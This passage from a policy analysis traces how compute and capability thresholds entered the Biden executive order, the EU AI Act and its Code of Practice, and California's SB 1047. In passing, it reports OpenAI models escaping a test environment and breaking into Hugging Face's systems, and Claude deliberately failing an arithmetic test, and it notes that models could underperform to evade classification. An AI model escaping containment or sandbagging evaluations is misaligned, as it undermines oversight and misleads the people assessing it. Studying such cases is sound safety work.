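President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, before the Commerce Department had issued a final rule. A follow-up order told White House advisers to immediately review everything agencies had done under Biden's order, according to the text on CustomsMobile, which republishes notes to the federal code. An order of June 2026 includes some similar tasks, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*.

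### Where 10^26 came from

The best documentary evidence points to RAND, a research organisation that has long worked for the American military. Its president, Jason Matheny, had directed the intelligence community's advanced research agency and worked on technology and national security in the Biden White House. Matheny testified to Congress three times in the spring and early summer of 2023, and the proposal became more specific each time. Jeff Alstott, a RAND scientist who had also worked on technology at the White House and in the intelligence community, testified in September.

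In March, *Challenges to U.S. National Security and Competitiveness Posed by AI* (Matheny, 2023) suggested tracking powerful computing hardware but gave no threshold. In April, *Artificial Intelligence* (Matheny, 2023) proposed using the Defense Production Act to make companies report large clusters, training runs and models. The figure of 10^26 operations appeared in June in *Advancing Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (Matheny, 2023), which also called for safety evaluations before release. *Preparing the Federal Response to Advanced Technologies* (Alstott, 2023) kept that figure and said a system of that size would be several times larger than any yet made.

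| Date in 2023 | Source | Training threshold | Cluster threshold | Tests of private companies' models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 March | Matheny | None | None | None specified |
| 19 April | Matheny | 10^27 "bit operations" | 1,000 chips | Research into evaluation methods |
| 22 June | Matheny | 10^26 operations | 1,000 chips | Safety evaluations and red-team tests before release |
| 19 September | Alstott | 10^26 operations | 10,000 chips | Independent assessment, with power to hold back unsafe models |
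| 30 October | Executive order | 10^26 operations | 10^20 operations per second | Companies report their own results |

The April figure may be a link to export control. Matheny did not define a "bit operation", but the chip rules multiply a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it handles. If the unit works the same way, the threshold for training on 16-bit numbers would be:

10^27 / 16 = 6.25 × 10^25 operations

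With 8-bit numbers it would be 1.25 × 10^26. The June figure could therefore be the April one, converted to a simpler unit and rounded. Neither testimony explains the change.

Matheny's June testimony is the earliest known public proposal of the 10^26 figure, which Anderljung and colleagues published as a possible threshold in July. Matheny may not have originated it. The July paper had 24 authors and would have taken time to write, so drafts could have circulated among people who advised Congress before he testified. The order does not record who chose the number.

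The evidence that RAND helped to write the order is stronger, although much of it is secondhand. In September 2024 Ted Cruz, the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee (2024), sent Matheny a hostile letter about RAND's part in what Cruz saw as a plan to control speech. The letter cites *Politico*'s reporting that RAND staff gave the White House "substantial" written drafts and were particularly involved in Section 4. It also says that Matheny had acknowledged RAND's help days before Biden signed the order, and that a RAND spokesperson later described this help as initial recommendations for some provisions. The two accounts differ over how much RAND contributed.

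Cruz's further claim that the order captured all six of Alstott's recommendations is an exaggeration. The order dealt with clusters, security and synthetic DNA screening, but its requirements were often weaker than Alstott's. For instance, Alstott wanted companies to maintain adequate security around powerful models, while the order only made them report what security they had. It also left out the independent assessment.

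The effects of the funding are harder to trace than the funding itself. According to the letter, Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker Holden Karnofsky co-founded, gave RAND $16 million in 2023 for work on the potential risks of advanced AI. Cruz called Open Philanthropy the charitable arm of AI companies, but its main funders were Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Moskovitz had also invested in Anthropic.

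The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) draws on government records to report that, while working at the White House between March 2021 and June 2022, Matheny recruited Ben Buchanan to help develop its AI policy. Buchanan came from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which Matheny had founded and which Open Philanthropy funded almost entirely at the time. Buchanan later helped design the restrictions on chip exports to China.

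These records show that people moved between a safety funder's grantees and the White House, but the records are about hiring, and Matheny left government 16 months before the order. Buchanan told the newspaper that he had followed all ethics rules and "answered only to President Biden and the senior White House staff". The Examiner notes that donors often support people who already agree with them. None of this shows that Open Philanthropy asked for a compute threshold.

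### Machinery, number and tests

The law and the survey programme support the view that national-security staff supplied the order's reporting system. Export-control officials already knew how to demand confidential information from companies, and they adapted an existing system. Safety researchers may have supplied the compute threshold and the tests, but the two groups' contributions may not have been separate. The earliest proposal in the table to use the Defense Production Act for AI training came from Matheny, who proposed a compute threshold at the same time.

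Matheny and Alstott are hard to place on either side of this division. They had worked in intelligence and at the White House, and they presented AI mainly as a matter of national security, but they also led or worked for an organisation with a large grant from the safety community's main funder. One research project Matheny recommended in June was to design AI agents that would "persistently follow a set of values in all situations", a central problem in alignment research. Outside RAND, the security think tank CNAS (2023) asked the White House in July to have data centres tracked and frontier models evaluated.

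If Matheny and Alstott count as members of the safety community, that community supplied the number and much of the reporting plan. They could also be counted as national-security officials, in which case people from the national-security tradition were recommending capability tests by June 2023. That would be evidence against claim A, though not very strong, because they had probably encountered the safety researchers' work by then.

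The Bureau of Industry and Security's proposal is a better test of claim A. Its export-control officials had a definition based on dangerous abilities available, and the order told Commerce to update the technical conditions as needed, but the officials proposed a trigger based only on compute and hardware. This fits the charitable reading of claim A, though other factors may also explain their choice. The order had already given them the number, the federal testing guidelines were new, and safety researchers recommended using compute to decide which planned models to examine.

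The order supports claim B on the content of the tests but offers little evidence about triggers. Its questions about self-replication almost certainly came from the safety community's work. But the order attached no consequences to a worrying answer, so it contained no evaluation-based trigger of the kind Anthropic had adopted a month earlier.

Alstott had proposed that independent assessors examine a frontier model before, during and after training, and that the government be able to hold back an unsafe model until the developer had fixed it. His precedent was the Federal Aviation Administration's review of rocket launches, which belongs to the older tradition of industrial safety. The order's drafters may have left out this power because the Defense Production Act offered a ready way to collect information, whereas stopping a company from releasing a model would have needed a much firmer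 legal basis.

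## The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act reserves its strictest duties on general-purpose models for those with "high-impact capabilities", so its trigger formally depends on what a model can do. In practice, developers count training compute to find out whether these duties apply to them. Negotiators added both ideas near the end of 2023, as neither was in the first draft, and took much of the legal form from EU laws on large online companies.

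### A draft based on product safety

The European Commission modelled its April 2021 proposal for the Act on EU product-safety law, the rules behind the CE mark on toys, lifts and medical devices. A manufacturer checks a product against legal requirements, usually with the help of technical standards, and some products also need a check by an independent body. The Commission applied this procedure to AI systems and sorted them by the purpose their provider intended. It proposed to ban a few uses, such as social scoring by public authorities. Systems for hiring, marking exams, credit scoring or border control would count as high-risk, as would AI that served as a safety component in certain regulated products. Chatbots and deepfakes would mostly need only a disclosure, and most other systems would face no new duties.

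The trigger was a system's intended use, not an input metric or a capability evaluation. A program that ranked job applicants was therefore high-risk whether it used a short statistical formula or an enormous neural network. Its provider had to test it before selling it, using measures suited to its purpose, but the results did not affect its classification.

This trigger works badly for a model that has no particular purpose. OpenAI's GPT-3, available since 2020, could summarise a contract or rank job applicants whether or not OpenAI intended those uses. Responsibility would usually have fallen on the company that built a hiring tool with it, even though that company could not see how OpenAI had trained the model.

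### How general-purpose models entered the Act

In November 2021 Slovenia, which then chaired the talks among member states, suggested leaving general-purpose systems outside the law unless someone put them to a listed use. In December 2022, a week after OpenAI released ChatGPT, member states adopted a stricter position. It would have extended some of the high-risk requirements to general-purpose systems that could be used in high-risk ways, once the Commission had worked out how to apply them.

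Campaigners with different concerns wanted the law to cover these systems. The Future of Life Institute had pressed for this since 2021, partly out of concern about catastrophic risk. In April 2023 the AI Now Institute, which focuses on corporate power and on harms such as discrimination, published a similar appeal with more than 50 signatories. Companies opposed such coverage. *TIME* reported that OpenAI had told EU officials in 2022 that GPT-3 was not in itself a high-risk system.

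Parliament's position of June 2023 covered every "foundation model", its term for a model trained on broad data and adaptable to many tasks, so it had no compute or capability threshold. Developers would have had to reduce foreseeable risks and have independent experts help evaluate their models. Members also asked for appropriate levels of "corrigibility", a term from alignment research for an AI system's readiness to let people correct it. Two months earlier, a dozen members working on the Act had written that they shared some of the concerns in the Future of Life Institute's open letter calling for a pause in AI training, though they found parts of it alarmist.

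A stricter tier for the most capable models became prominent in the talks in the autumn, when Spain was chairing them. In November France, Germany and Italy objected. They wanted the law to regulate uses of AI and leave model developers to codes of conduct. Two European developers, Mistral in France and Aleph Alpha in Germany, had lobbied for lighter rules, and one of Mistral's advisers, Cédric O, had been France's digital minister. Negotiators nevertheless agreed on two tiers in December, presuming that any model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP belonged in the upper one. The Council of the EU's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) prints Parliament's final text with additions to the original proposal in bold, including the whole chapter on general-purpose models.

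President Biden had signed his order, with its threshold of 10^26 operations, less than six weeks before the deal. If the rumoured figure of 2 × 10^25 for GPT-4 was right, that model was above the EU's threshold of 10^25 but below the American one. The Act's recitals, the explanatory passages before its articles, include no reason for choosing that number. Clark estimated in March 2024 that a training run of 10^25 operations would cost about $10 million, and predicted that the EU would have to regulate far more companies and systems than it expected. By mid-2025 Epoch AI, a research group that tracks training runs, had counted more than 30 models above the threshold.

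### From training compute to legal duties

Under Article 51, a general-purpose model is classed as one "with systemic risk" if it has high-impact capabilities, defined as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. These are evaluated with suitable technical tools, including indicators and benchmarks. A model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is presumed to have them. The European Commission's *Article 51* page shows that this original threshold was still in the text in July 2026. *Recital 111* describes compute as only "one of the relevant approximations" and calls for an initial threshold that the Commission would adjust and supplement with benchmarks.

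The criterion compares a model with the best models of the day and does not test whether it can do anything dangerous. The *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) confirm that the European Commission does not read the criterion as a fixed level. A model could therefore leave the upper tier because its rivals have overtaken it, even if it is as dangerous as before.

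A fixed threshold also matches a relative criterion less well as training compute grows. Heim and Koessler estimate that training compute grows about fourfold a year. At that pace, the largest training runs would be 64 times bigger after three years, and the threshold would cover many models well behind the frontier. The European Commission can change the threshold or add others through a delegated act, a form of secondary legislation.

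Under Article 52, a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold or learning that it will. Because companies plan large training runs well ahead, the Commission expects them to estimate the total compute before the main run begins and to keep checking it if the estimate is below 10^25. The notification must state the compute to two significant figures and explain the method.

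The developer can argue in the notification that the model "exceptionally" does not present systemic risks. According to the guidelines, the developer should supply evidence such as benchmark results, or forecasts of them if the model is unfinished. The developer bears the burden of proof and must continue to meet its duties while the Commission considers the case. It cannot use safeguards as an argument, because in the Commission's view a model with safeguards still poses risks that someone has to manage. If the Commission accepts the argument, the developer must notify it again when the facts change substantially.

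For models that the number misses, the Commission has a power of designation, which it can use on its own initiative or after a warning from a panel of independent scientists. It has to find that a model has capabilities or an impact equivalent to those of the most advanced models. Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 13 Criteria for the Designation of General-Purpose AI models* reproduces the seven criteria:

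- the number of parameters
- the quality or size of the training data
- training compute, or a substitute such as cost or energy use
- the kinds of input and output, such as text or biological sequences
- benchmarks and evaluations, including the model's autonomy and the tools it can use
- reach in the EU market, which officials presume to be high at 10,000 registered business users
- the number of registered end users

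A developer can ask for a reassessment after six months if it has new reasons.

Once a model is classified in the upper tier, *Article 55* requires its developer to evaluate it with up-to-date methods, including adversarial testing (red-teaming). The developer must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and its hardware from attack. Models usually enter this tier because of the compute used to train them, so the compute threshold usually triggers the compulsory capability evaluations.

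### Two models under the Act

The large and small models from the earlier example show the strengths and weaknesses of these rules. The large model took 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP to train and fails tests of hacking ability, while the small model, trained mostly on code, took 1.2 × 10^23 FLOP and passes them.

| Step | Large model, weak at hacking | Small model, strong at hacking |
|---|---|---|
| General-purpose model? | Yes | Only if it can also do a wide range of other tasks |
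| Presumed to have high-impact capabilities? | Yes, at 3.6 times the threshold | No |
| Notification | Required, probably before training begins | Not required |
| Rebuttal | Possible, with evidence such as benchmark results | Not needed |
| Designation | Not needed | Possible, if the Commission learns about the model |
| Article 55 duties | Apply unless the Commission accepts a rebuttal | Apply only after designation |

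Doing poorly on the hacking tests would not get the large model out of the upper tier, because the Act covers many other risks, including major accidents, disruption of critical sectors and damage to democratic processes (Recital 110). The developer would have a better argument if the model scored well below the current leaders on general benchmarks. That could be a strong case for a model of that size in late 2026.

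The small model might fall outside the chapter because it is specialised. The Commission treats a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language, or images or video from text. Code counts as text, so the small model just meets this test. But the guidelines exempt models that can competently perform only a narrow set of tasks, such as transcribing speech. A model that was excellent at breaking into computers but poor at everything else could therefore be exempt, and the Commission would then have no power to designate it under these rules.

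If the small model were versatile enough to count as general-purpose, its developer would have to keep documentation and follow a copyright policy, but would not have to notify the Commission. Under the guidelines, only compute can trigger a notification until the Commission adopts a delegated act. This seems inconsistent with Article 52, which requires notification whenever a model has high-impact capabilities. The Commission could still designate the model if someone alerted it to the danger, much as American officials could call in a small chemical site.

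### Borrowing from the laws on online platforms

The EU had already tied "systemic risk" to a number in the Digital Services Act of 2022. Under that law, the Commission designates online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population. Their operators must assess and reduce risks such as the spread of illegal content and harm to elections, and pay for an independent audit.

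The number of users is a more direct measure of potential harm than training compute, since a false rumour on a platform with 45 million users can reach all of them. This may be why the AI Act allows a rebuttal, while a platform of that size cannot avoid designation by showing that it is harmless.

The AI Act and the Digital Services Act can now both apply to the same product. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* that the Commission has designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine under the Digital Services Act. Uuk also summarises an analysis by the researcher Lena-Maria Böswald, who regards that law as the main framework for risks from the chatbot's design and use, such as those to elections and children. The AI Act is still needed because the Digital Services Act does not regulate how companies build or train models.

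A closer legal model for the AI Act's trigger is the Digital Markets Act, the EU's competition law for the largest technology companies, also passed in 2022. It presumes that a company is a "gatekeeper" if it meets a financial threshold and has at least 45 million monthly end users and 10,000 yearly business users in the EU. The company must notify the Commission and can present "sufficiently substantiated arguments" that, exceptionally, it is not a gatekeeper. Article 52 of the AI Act uses the same phrase in an almost identical sentence, and the threshold of 10,000 business users also appears in Annex XIII of the AI Act. The Commission's guidelines repeat the Digital Markets Act's standard for a successful rebuttal, which requires arguments "manifestly calling into question" the presumption.

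The similarities are too close to be a coincidence. Whoever suggested using compute, EU lawyers put it into a procedure they had written for competition law. Decisions under that law give some idea of how a rebuttal might go. In September 2023 the Commission accepted rebuttals for Gmail and Outlook.com but rejected one from ByteDance, TikTok's owner. An EU court upheld that rejection in 2024.

Some advisers would give user numbers a larger role. Röttger, Hovy and colleagues (2025) examined reach for the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's scientific service, in *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk*. CADE's *EU researchers propose reach as a new measure of systemic risk* describes the result as a technical framework for measuring and reporting how many people use a model. Counting users can identify a mediocre model on which millions of people rely, but it would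 miss a dangerous model with a few dozen users and can't be done before release.

### The guidelines and the Code of Practice

The threshold of 10^23 FLOP for counting as a general-purpose model at all comes from guidelines that the Commission published in July 2025, shortly before the duties on such models began to apply. The Act itself defines a general-purpose model as one that can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. The Commission decided that it was not feasible to list the tasks and the necessary level of skill. It chose compute because it combines the size of the model and the amount of training data in a single number that developers can estimate fairly easily. The Commission called compute "an imperfect proxy" and left open the possibility of using benchmarks later.

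Their reasons resemble those CoCom's members gave in 1990 for choosing a formula over benchmarks. The Commission did allow exceptions in both directions, so a model above 10^23 FLOP can turn out not to be general-purpose, and a model below it can exceptionally qualify.

The Code of Practice, also published in July 2025, covers what happens after classification. It is voluntary, but a developer can rely on it to show compliance with Article 55. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused.

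Developers that sign the safety chapter must assess at least four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over the model; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. For each risk, they generally set "systemic risk tiers", which must be measurable and defined by what the model can do. At least one tier must be higher than any the model has reached, and the developer must estimate when a future model might exceed the current tier. If the risk is unacceptable, the developer must take measures to reduce it before going ahead.

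Suppose a developer sets one cyber tier at finding known flaws in unprotected software and the next at breaking into a well-defended company network without help. If tests put a new model in the second tier, the developer would have to apply the safeguards it had specified for that tier, and could not release the model if too much risk remained. Reaching a capability threshold therefore triggers a duty, much as it does in the companies' own frameworks. Compute has a smaller role in the Code, as one of several possible signals for when to run a quick evaluation during development.

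Providers still choose most of the thresholds. Martino Lena (2026) argues in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs' Safety Claims* that providers' own criteria partly define compliance and what counts as "frontier". Providers also decide which evaluations are conclusive and when to stop testing. Martino Lena proposes that they disclose these choices in a public taxonomy, without being required to make any particular choice.

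Safety researchers helped write the Code. The chairs of its safety chapter included Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who has warned of catastrophic risks from AI, and the vice-chairs included Markus Anderljung, lead author of *Frontier AI Regulation*. The Code also reflects best practice in other safety-critical industries in its rules on who within a company must own, monitor and check each risk, according to the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026).

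### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission's AI Office gained the power to enforce these rules on 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate models itself and require corrective measures. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) gives the maximum fine as 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about Article 55. The Office therefore already had a working list of these providers. As of early December 2026, it does not appear to have announced any designation under Annex XIII or any decision on a rebuttal, so the 10^25 presumption seems to be the only trigger in use so far.

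That may reflect the Office's size as much as its preferences. Its AI safety unit has only about 40 people, according to Uuk. One person can check a compute estimate in an afternoon using a developer's figures, but finding an unreported small model and proving that it matches the most advanced ones could take a team months.

In July, OpenAI models escaped from a restricted test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Uuk calls the case murky for enforcement because the Act generally exempts testing before a model's release. A developer may have to notify the Commission of a model before training it, yet some of the most dangerous behaviour can occur at a stage when many of the duties may not apply. A better compute threshold or benchmark would not fix this, because the problem is when the law applies, not which models it covers.

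### Replacing compute with benchmarks

The Joint Research Centre has advised on the Act since 2020. Between September 2024 and June 2025 it ran a pool of 15 outside experts, who produced six studies on how to classify models. One of these, *A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models* (Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren, 2025), showed how the Commission could apply the capability criterion directly.

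Their method depends on the fact that models which do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others. They use principal component analysis, a statistical technique that finds the combinations of scores which best account for the differences between models. In earlier work by Ruan and colleagues, three such combinations explained 97 percent of the variation. Hobbhahn and colleagues use the technique to give each benchmark a weight, then compare a model's weighted total with that of a reference model:

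w₁b₁ + w₂b₂ + … ≥ reference total

Each b is a benchmark score and each w is its weight. The study's worked example covers more than 30 models and four benchmarks, which test general knowledge, graduate-level science, mathematics and programming. The figures below are invented to show the arithmetic.

| Benchmark | Weight | Reference model | New general model | Hacking specialist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
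| General knowledge | 0.2 | 70 | 65 | 40 |
| Science | 0.3 | 50 | 55 | 30 |
| Mathematics | 0.3 | 60 | 75 | 40 |
| Programming | 0.2 | 90 | 85 | 95 |
| Weighted total | | 65 | 69 | 48 |

The general model qualifies although it scores lower than the reference model on two of the four benchmarks. The specialist does not qualify, even though it has the best programming score. To save money, the researchers would stop testing a model that did poorly on individual benchmarks, so the specialist might not complete all four.

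This proposal would improve on compute in one respect, because scores also reflect the quality of the training data and algorithms. A small model that matched the leaders would qualify however little compute it had used. But the method measures general ability, as the Act's definition requires, so it would still miss a model that was dangerous in only one field. The researchers point out that programming benchmarks would not help assess biological capabilities.

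The study uses OpenAI's GPT-4o as the reference model in its example and leaves the actual choice to the authorities. GPT-4o was released in May 2024 and is far behind the leading models of late 2026, which illustrates why the study recommends updating the reference model and the benchmarks every six months. A company could also make a model underperform to avoid classification. The lead author, Marius Hobbhahn, runs Apollo Research, whose staff conducted the experiment in which Claude failed an arithmetic test on purpose. The study includes measures to prevent such deliberate underperformance.

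Benchmark scores also can't fully replace the compute threshold, because they are available only after a model has been trained. The Commission could ask for forecasts of the scores before training, as it already does when a developer contests a model's classification, but a forecast is easier to dispute than a count of operations. It seems more practical to use compute for early notification and benchmarks to correct the classification once the model exists. Recital 111 suggests a similar approach.

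### The Act and the two claims

The Act's first draft is evidence against the claim that regulators from the older traditions would have produced only input thresholds. Product-safety officials wrote it before the safety community's work on dangerous-capability tests, and they chose intended use as the trigger. The Act later took from platform law the use of user numbers, the right to rebut a classification, and perhaps the idea of giving regulators a power of designation. Even on a charitable reading of the claim, regulators in these traditions were willing to look beyond quantities and specification sheets, although none of these triggers required a test of what a model could do.

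Later practice supports the charitable reading better. Commission officials twice applied a legal definition based on capability, once for general-purpose models and once for models with systemic risk, and both times they did so mainly through compute. They had the power to add benchmarks, and they had a study explaining how. They chose compute partly because they were a small office being cautious with a new law. Safety researchers had also recommended compute as a first filter, so the choice does not show what the officials would have done without that advice.

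Claim B, that evaluation-based triggers came from the safety community, does not hold equally for the two levels of the Act. The community contributed less to the scope trigger than its wording suggests. "High-impact capabilities" are general abilities of a kind that academic and company researchers had measured with benchmarks for years, and the procedure around them comes from competition law. The public record does not show who first proposed making these capabilities the legal criterion.

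The duty triggers in the Code of Practice are among the clearest evidence for claim B in any legislation. Members of the community helped write the triggers, which closely resemble the company frameworks the community had promoted since 2023. Recital 110 shows the same influence. It mentions models "self-replicating" and control problems "relating to alignment with human intent". The recital attributes these concerns to "international approaches", and much of its wording matches a code of conduct that the G7 countries published on 30 October 2023. The concern about self-replication passed from ARC Evals' tests to company commitments at the White House and then to the G7 code before it reached European law, so an EU official could have included it without reading the original research.

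## State bills in California, New York, Illinois and Massachusetts

California's SB 1047 never became law, but its drafts show how legislators changed their choice of trigger for AI rules. The first draft, from February 2024, covered models based on both training compute and performance, and it exempted developers from most duties if they could rule out dangerous capabilities. By August, coverage depended only on compute and cost. The laws that California and New York have enacted since then base coverage on compute and revenue, and they let companies set their own capability thresholds.

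### Who was behind SB 1047

State senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 on 7 February 2024. The Senate Judiciary Committee's April staff analysis, *SB 1047* (2024), names three sponsors, which in California are outside groups that champion a bill. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund is the advocacy arm of the nonprofit that organised a 2023 statement on the risk of extinction from AI, so it belongs to the AI safety community. Encode Justice is a youth-led group that campaigns on AI, and Economic Security California Action works mainly on economic policy.

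The bill's texts and the committees' analyses don't record who wrote each trigger. The sponsors were involved in the details, since a later analysis explains the purpose of one exception "according to the author and sponsors". Wiener told a town hall that he had rejected advocates' proposals to make companies get a licence before training models above a certain size.

### The February version

As Wiener introduced it, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024) covered any model trained with more than 10^26 operations in 2024, as well as any model likely to perform similarly on the benchmarks commonly used for leading models. A model with similar general capability would still have been covered if it scored low on one benchmark.

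Developers of covered models then had to go through several steps:

1. Before training, the developer had to determine whether it could make a "positive safety determination". This meant reasonably excluding the possibility that the model would have a "hazardous capability" or come close to having one.
2. If it could not, it had to protect the model from theft, make sure it could shut the model down, and write a safety protocol. The protocol had to name specific tests and the results that would count as safe. The developer could not start training if an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained.
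3. After training, it had to test the model's capabilities. If the results now supported a positive safety determination, most of the remaining duties ended.
4. If they did not, the developer needed safeguards before release, and could not release the model while an unreasonable risk remained.

A hazardous capability was one that would make certain disasters significantly easier to cause: mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; $500 million of damage, either from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure or from a model doing things that would be crimes if a human did them; or something comparably severe. A capability counted even if it appeared only after outside experts fine-tuned the model to bring it out. Shevlane and colleagues had recommended the same kind of testing a year earlier.

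The Future of Life Institute, which supported the bill, told the Senate committee that nobody could easily assess in early testing whether a model might cause $500 million of damage. It wanted to remove that figure for cyberattacks and autonomous crimes.

The February version used a two-stage trigger of the kind that Heim and Koessler recommended later that year. Compute or general performance brought a model under review, and an evaluation of dangerous capabilities then determined whether most of the duties applied. The EU AI Act also lets a developer contest a model's classification, but the outcome depends mainly on whether the model matches the most advanced ones, whereas California's test was whether the model could help cause a catastrophe.

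A developer could also get the exemption without new tests by showing that its model would score lower on all the relevant benchmarks than a model that had already qualified, or than an uncovered model that plainly lacked hazardous capabilities. A company well behind the leaders could therefore have relied on the leaders' test results.

The 400-billion-parameter model in the earlier examples used 3.6 × 10^25 operations, well below 10^26. But if better algorithms have the same effect as doubling compute every nine months, a model trained with that much compute would match a 10^26 model after about 13 months, and the performance clause would then cover it. The clause would not have covered the small model that specialised in hacking, because it depended on general benchmarks.

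### Reasons for 10^26 and for the performance clause

Wiener told the Senate committee that a model's average performance depends predictably on its training compute, although performance on any single task is harder to predict. The largest models so far had used about 10^25 operations, and tests by developers and independent auditors had found no hazardous capabilities in them but some warning signs. He therefore thought it prudent to test models above 10^26 operations before deployment. The committee's staff added that the bill used the same threshold as President Biden's executive order.

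The performance clause was meant to keep the bill up to date as training became more efficient. *Thoughts on SB 1047*, a post on the forum LessWrong, treats the clause as part of the compute threshold, one of two mechanisms for aiming the bill's requirements at models that could cause massive harm.

An industry coalition led by the California Chamber of Commerce objected that nobody could tell what the clause meant in practice. It also argued that model size was the wrong measure of risk, because smaller or weaker models could be more dangerous than larger ones. The committee's staff shared the first concern and asked who would decide which benchmarks were "commonly used".

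Legislators first tried to fix the wording of the performance clause. By late March, it covered a model trained with enough compute that it could reasonably be expected to perform as well as a model trained with 10^26 operations in 2024. A developer could estimate this at least roughly before training. The text that the California Legislature printed on 8 April also removed the words "in 2024" from the basic compute threshold, where earlier drafting had left them by mistake. The Senate passed the bill 32 to 1 with the performance clause still in it.

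### Cost replaces performance

Shortly before the next round of amendments, Wiener announced at a town hall that a covered model would also have to cost at least $100 million to train. Transformer's *Wiener* quotes him explaining, "We're not looking to cover startups." Ari Kagan, who spoke for one of the sponsors, said the definition was meant to cover an extraordinarily small number of companies that spent hundreds of millions of dollars on training.

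The 5 June 2024 text of the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* added the cost condition and deleted the performance clause. According to MultiState's *California Narrows Its Model-Level AI Proposal*, these changes should make clear that the bill does not apply to smaller models, but supporters of regulation thought they weakened the bill's original intent and would make it obsolete sooner.

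Before June, SB 1047 covered a model if it exceeded 10^26 operations *or* was likely to perform as well as a model that did. After the change, a model had to exceed 10^26 operations *and* cost more than $100 million. In *SB 1047 Is Weakened*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz called this "The Big Flip" and pointed out that the old definition would have become stricter over time, while the new one would become looser as computing got cheaper.

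The estimates that Heim, Koessler, Pistillo and their colleagues cite give an idea of the difference. Suppose that better algorithms are worth a doubling of compute every nine months, that 10^26 operations cost $70 million in 2024, and that the compute a dollar buys doubles every 2.1 years. After three years, the smallest general-purpose model covered by each version would need:

With the performance clause: 10^26 / 2^4 ≈ 6 × 10^24 operations

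With the cost condition: 10^26 × (100/70) × 2^(3/2.1) ≈ 3.8 × 10^26 operations

The second figure is about 60 times the first, or slightly more if the $100 million rises with inflation, as the bill provided. Mowshowitz nevertheless thought the practical effect might be small. He expected the most advanced models to cost far more than $100 million soon, so any model below the limit would be less capable than one someone had already tested.

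### The end of the exemption

In June an Assembly committee proposed removing the exemption as well. By then Wiener had renamed it the "limited duty exemption" and relaxed its standard, so a developer had to give only "reasonable assurance" that the model had no hazardous capability.

The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* (2024) says one reason for the change was that developers had to assess a model before it existed. The Chamber of Commerce called this a "perpetual catch-22", because a company could not test a model without training it and, as the Chamber read the bill, could not train it without first testing it. The Senate committee had already called this a misreading, explaining that developers only had to determine whether they could rule out hazardous capabilities, and if they could not, they could take precautions, train the model and then test it.

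The Assembly committee's other, more fundamental reason was that completely exempting some advanced models made little sense when the bill was based on the premise that they were "inherently risky above a certain compute threshold". The committee thought all developers above the threshold should have to assess the risks.

The amendment therefore made the bill stricter for companies with harmless models, and safety advocates regretted it. *Thoughts on SB 1047* argues that removing the exemption made the bill more costly without improving safety. Mowshowitz had praised the exemption for sparing companies whose models were clearly behind the frontier.

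The same committee doubted that 10^26 would remain the right number. It thought a model trained with 10^25 operations might one day be able to cause a catastrophe, or that models trained with 10^26 might prove harmless and testing them all would overwhelm the regulator. It therefore gave a new state body power to reset the compute threshold starting in 2027, but only the legislature could change the $100 million threshold.

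The original developer remained responsible for a modified copy of its model unless someone had fine-tuned it with at least 3 × 10^25 operations, nearly a third of the compute needed for a model to be covered. OpenAI said that a model's behaviour began to change after fine-tuning on 50 to 100 examples, or roughly 200,000 tokens, whereas it had trained GPT-4 on about 13 trillion tokens, according to leaked figures. The committee questioned whether a developer could guarantee that its model would remain safe after fine-tuning up to the 3 × 10^25 limit.

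### The bill that reached the governor

In August Wiener made further changes in response to industry and open-source developers. Campus Technology's *California AI Regulation Bill Advances to Assembly Vote with Key Amendments* (2024) reports that he removed the Frontier Model Division and replaced criminal penalties for false statements with civil ones. Under the changes described in the *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, anyone fine-tuning a covered model would have to spend at least $10 million to count as its developer, and no agency could change this minimum. At the 2024 price of $70 million for 10^26 operations, reaching the existing fine-tuning threshold already cost about $21 million, so the new minimum would have made no difference until computing became much cheaper.

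| Version of SB 1047 | What decided coverage | Could testing exempt a model? |
|---|---|---|
| 7 February 2024 | More than 10^26 operations, or similar general performance | Yes, if the developer could rule out hazardous capabilities |
| 5 June 2024 | More than 10^26 operations and a cost above $100 million | Yes, with "reasonable assurance" |
| 18 June 2024, as the committee proposed | The same, with a compute threshold that a state body could change from 2027 | No |
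| Late August 2024, final | The same, with a $10 million minimum for fine-tuning | No |

The final text, which the California Legislature passed on 28 and 29 August, still used evaluations to determine a developer's duties. Before training a covered model, a developer had to write a testing procedure for judging whether the model posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and could not release the model if it did. From 2026 an outside auditor would have checked every year whether the developer was complying with the law, but the developer would still have designed the tests.

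### Newsom's veto

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) said the key question was whether to regulate models by the cost and amount of computation or to evaluate "the system's actual risks regardless of these factors". He warned that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller, specialised models might be equally or more dangerous.

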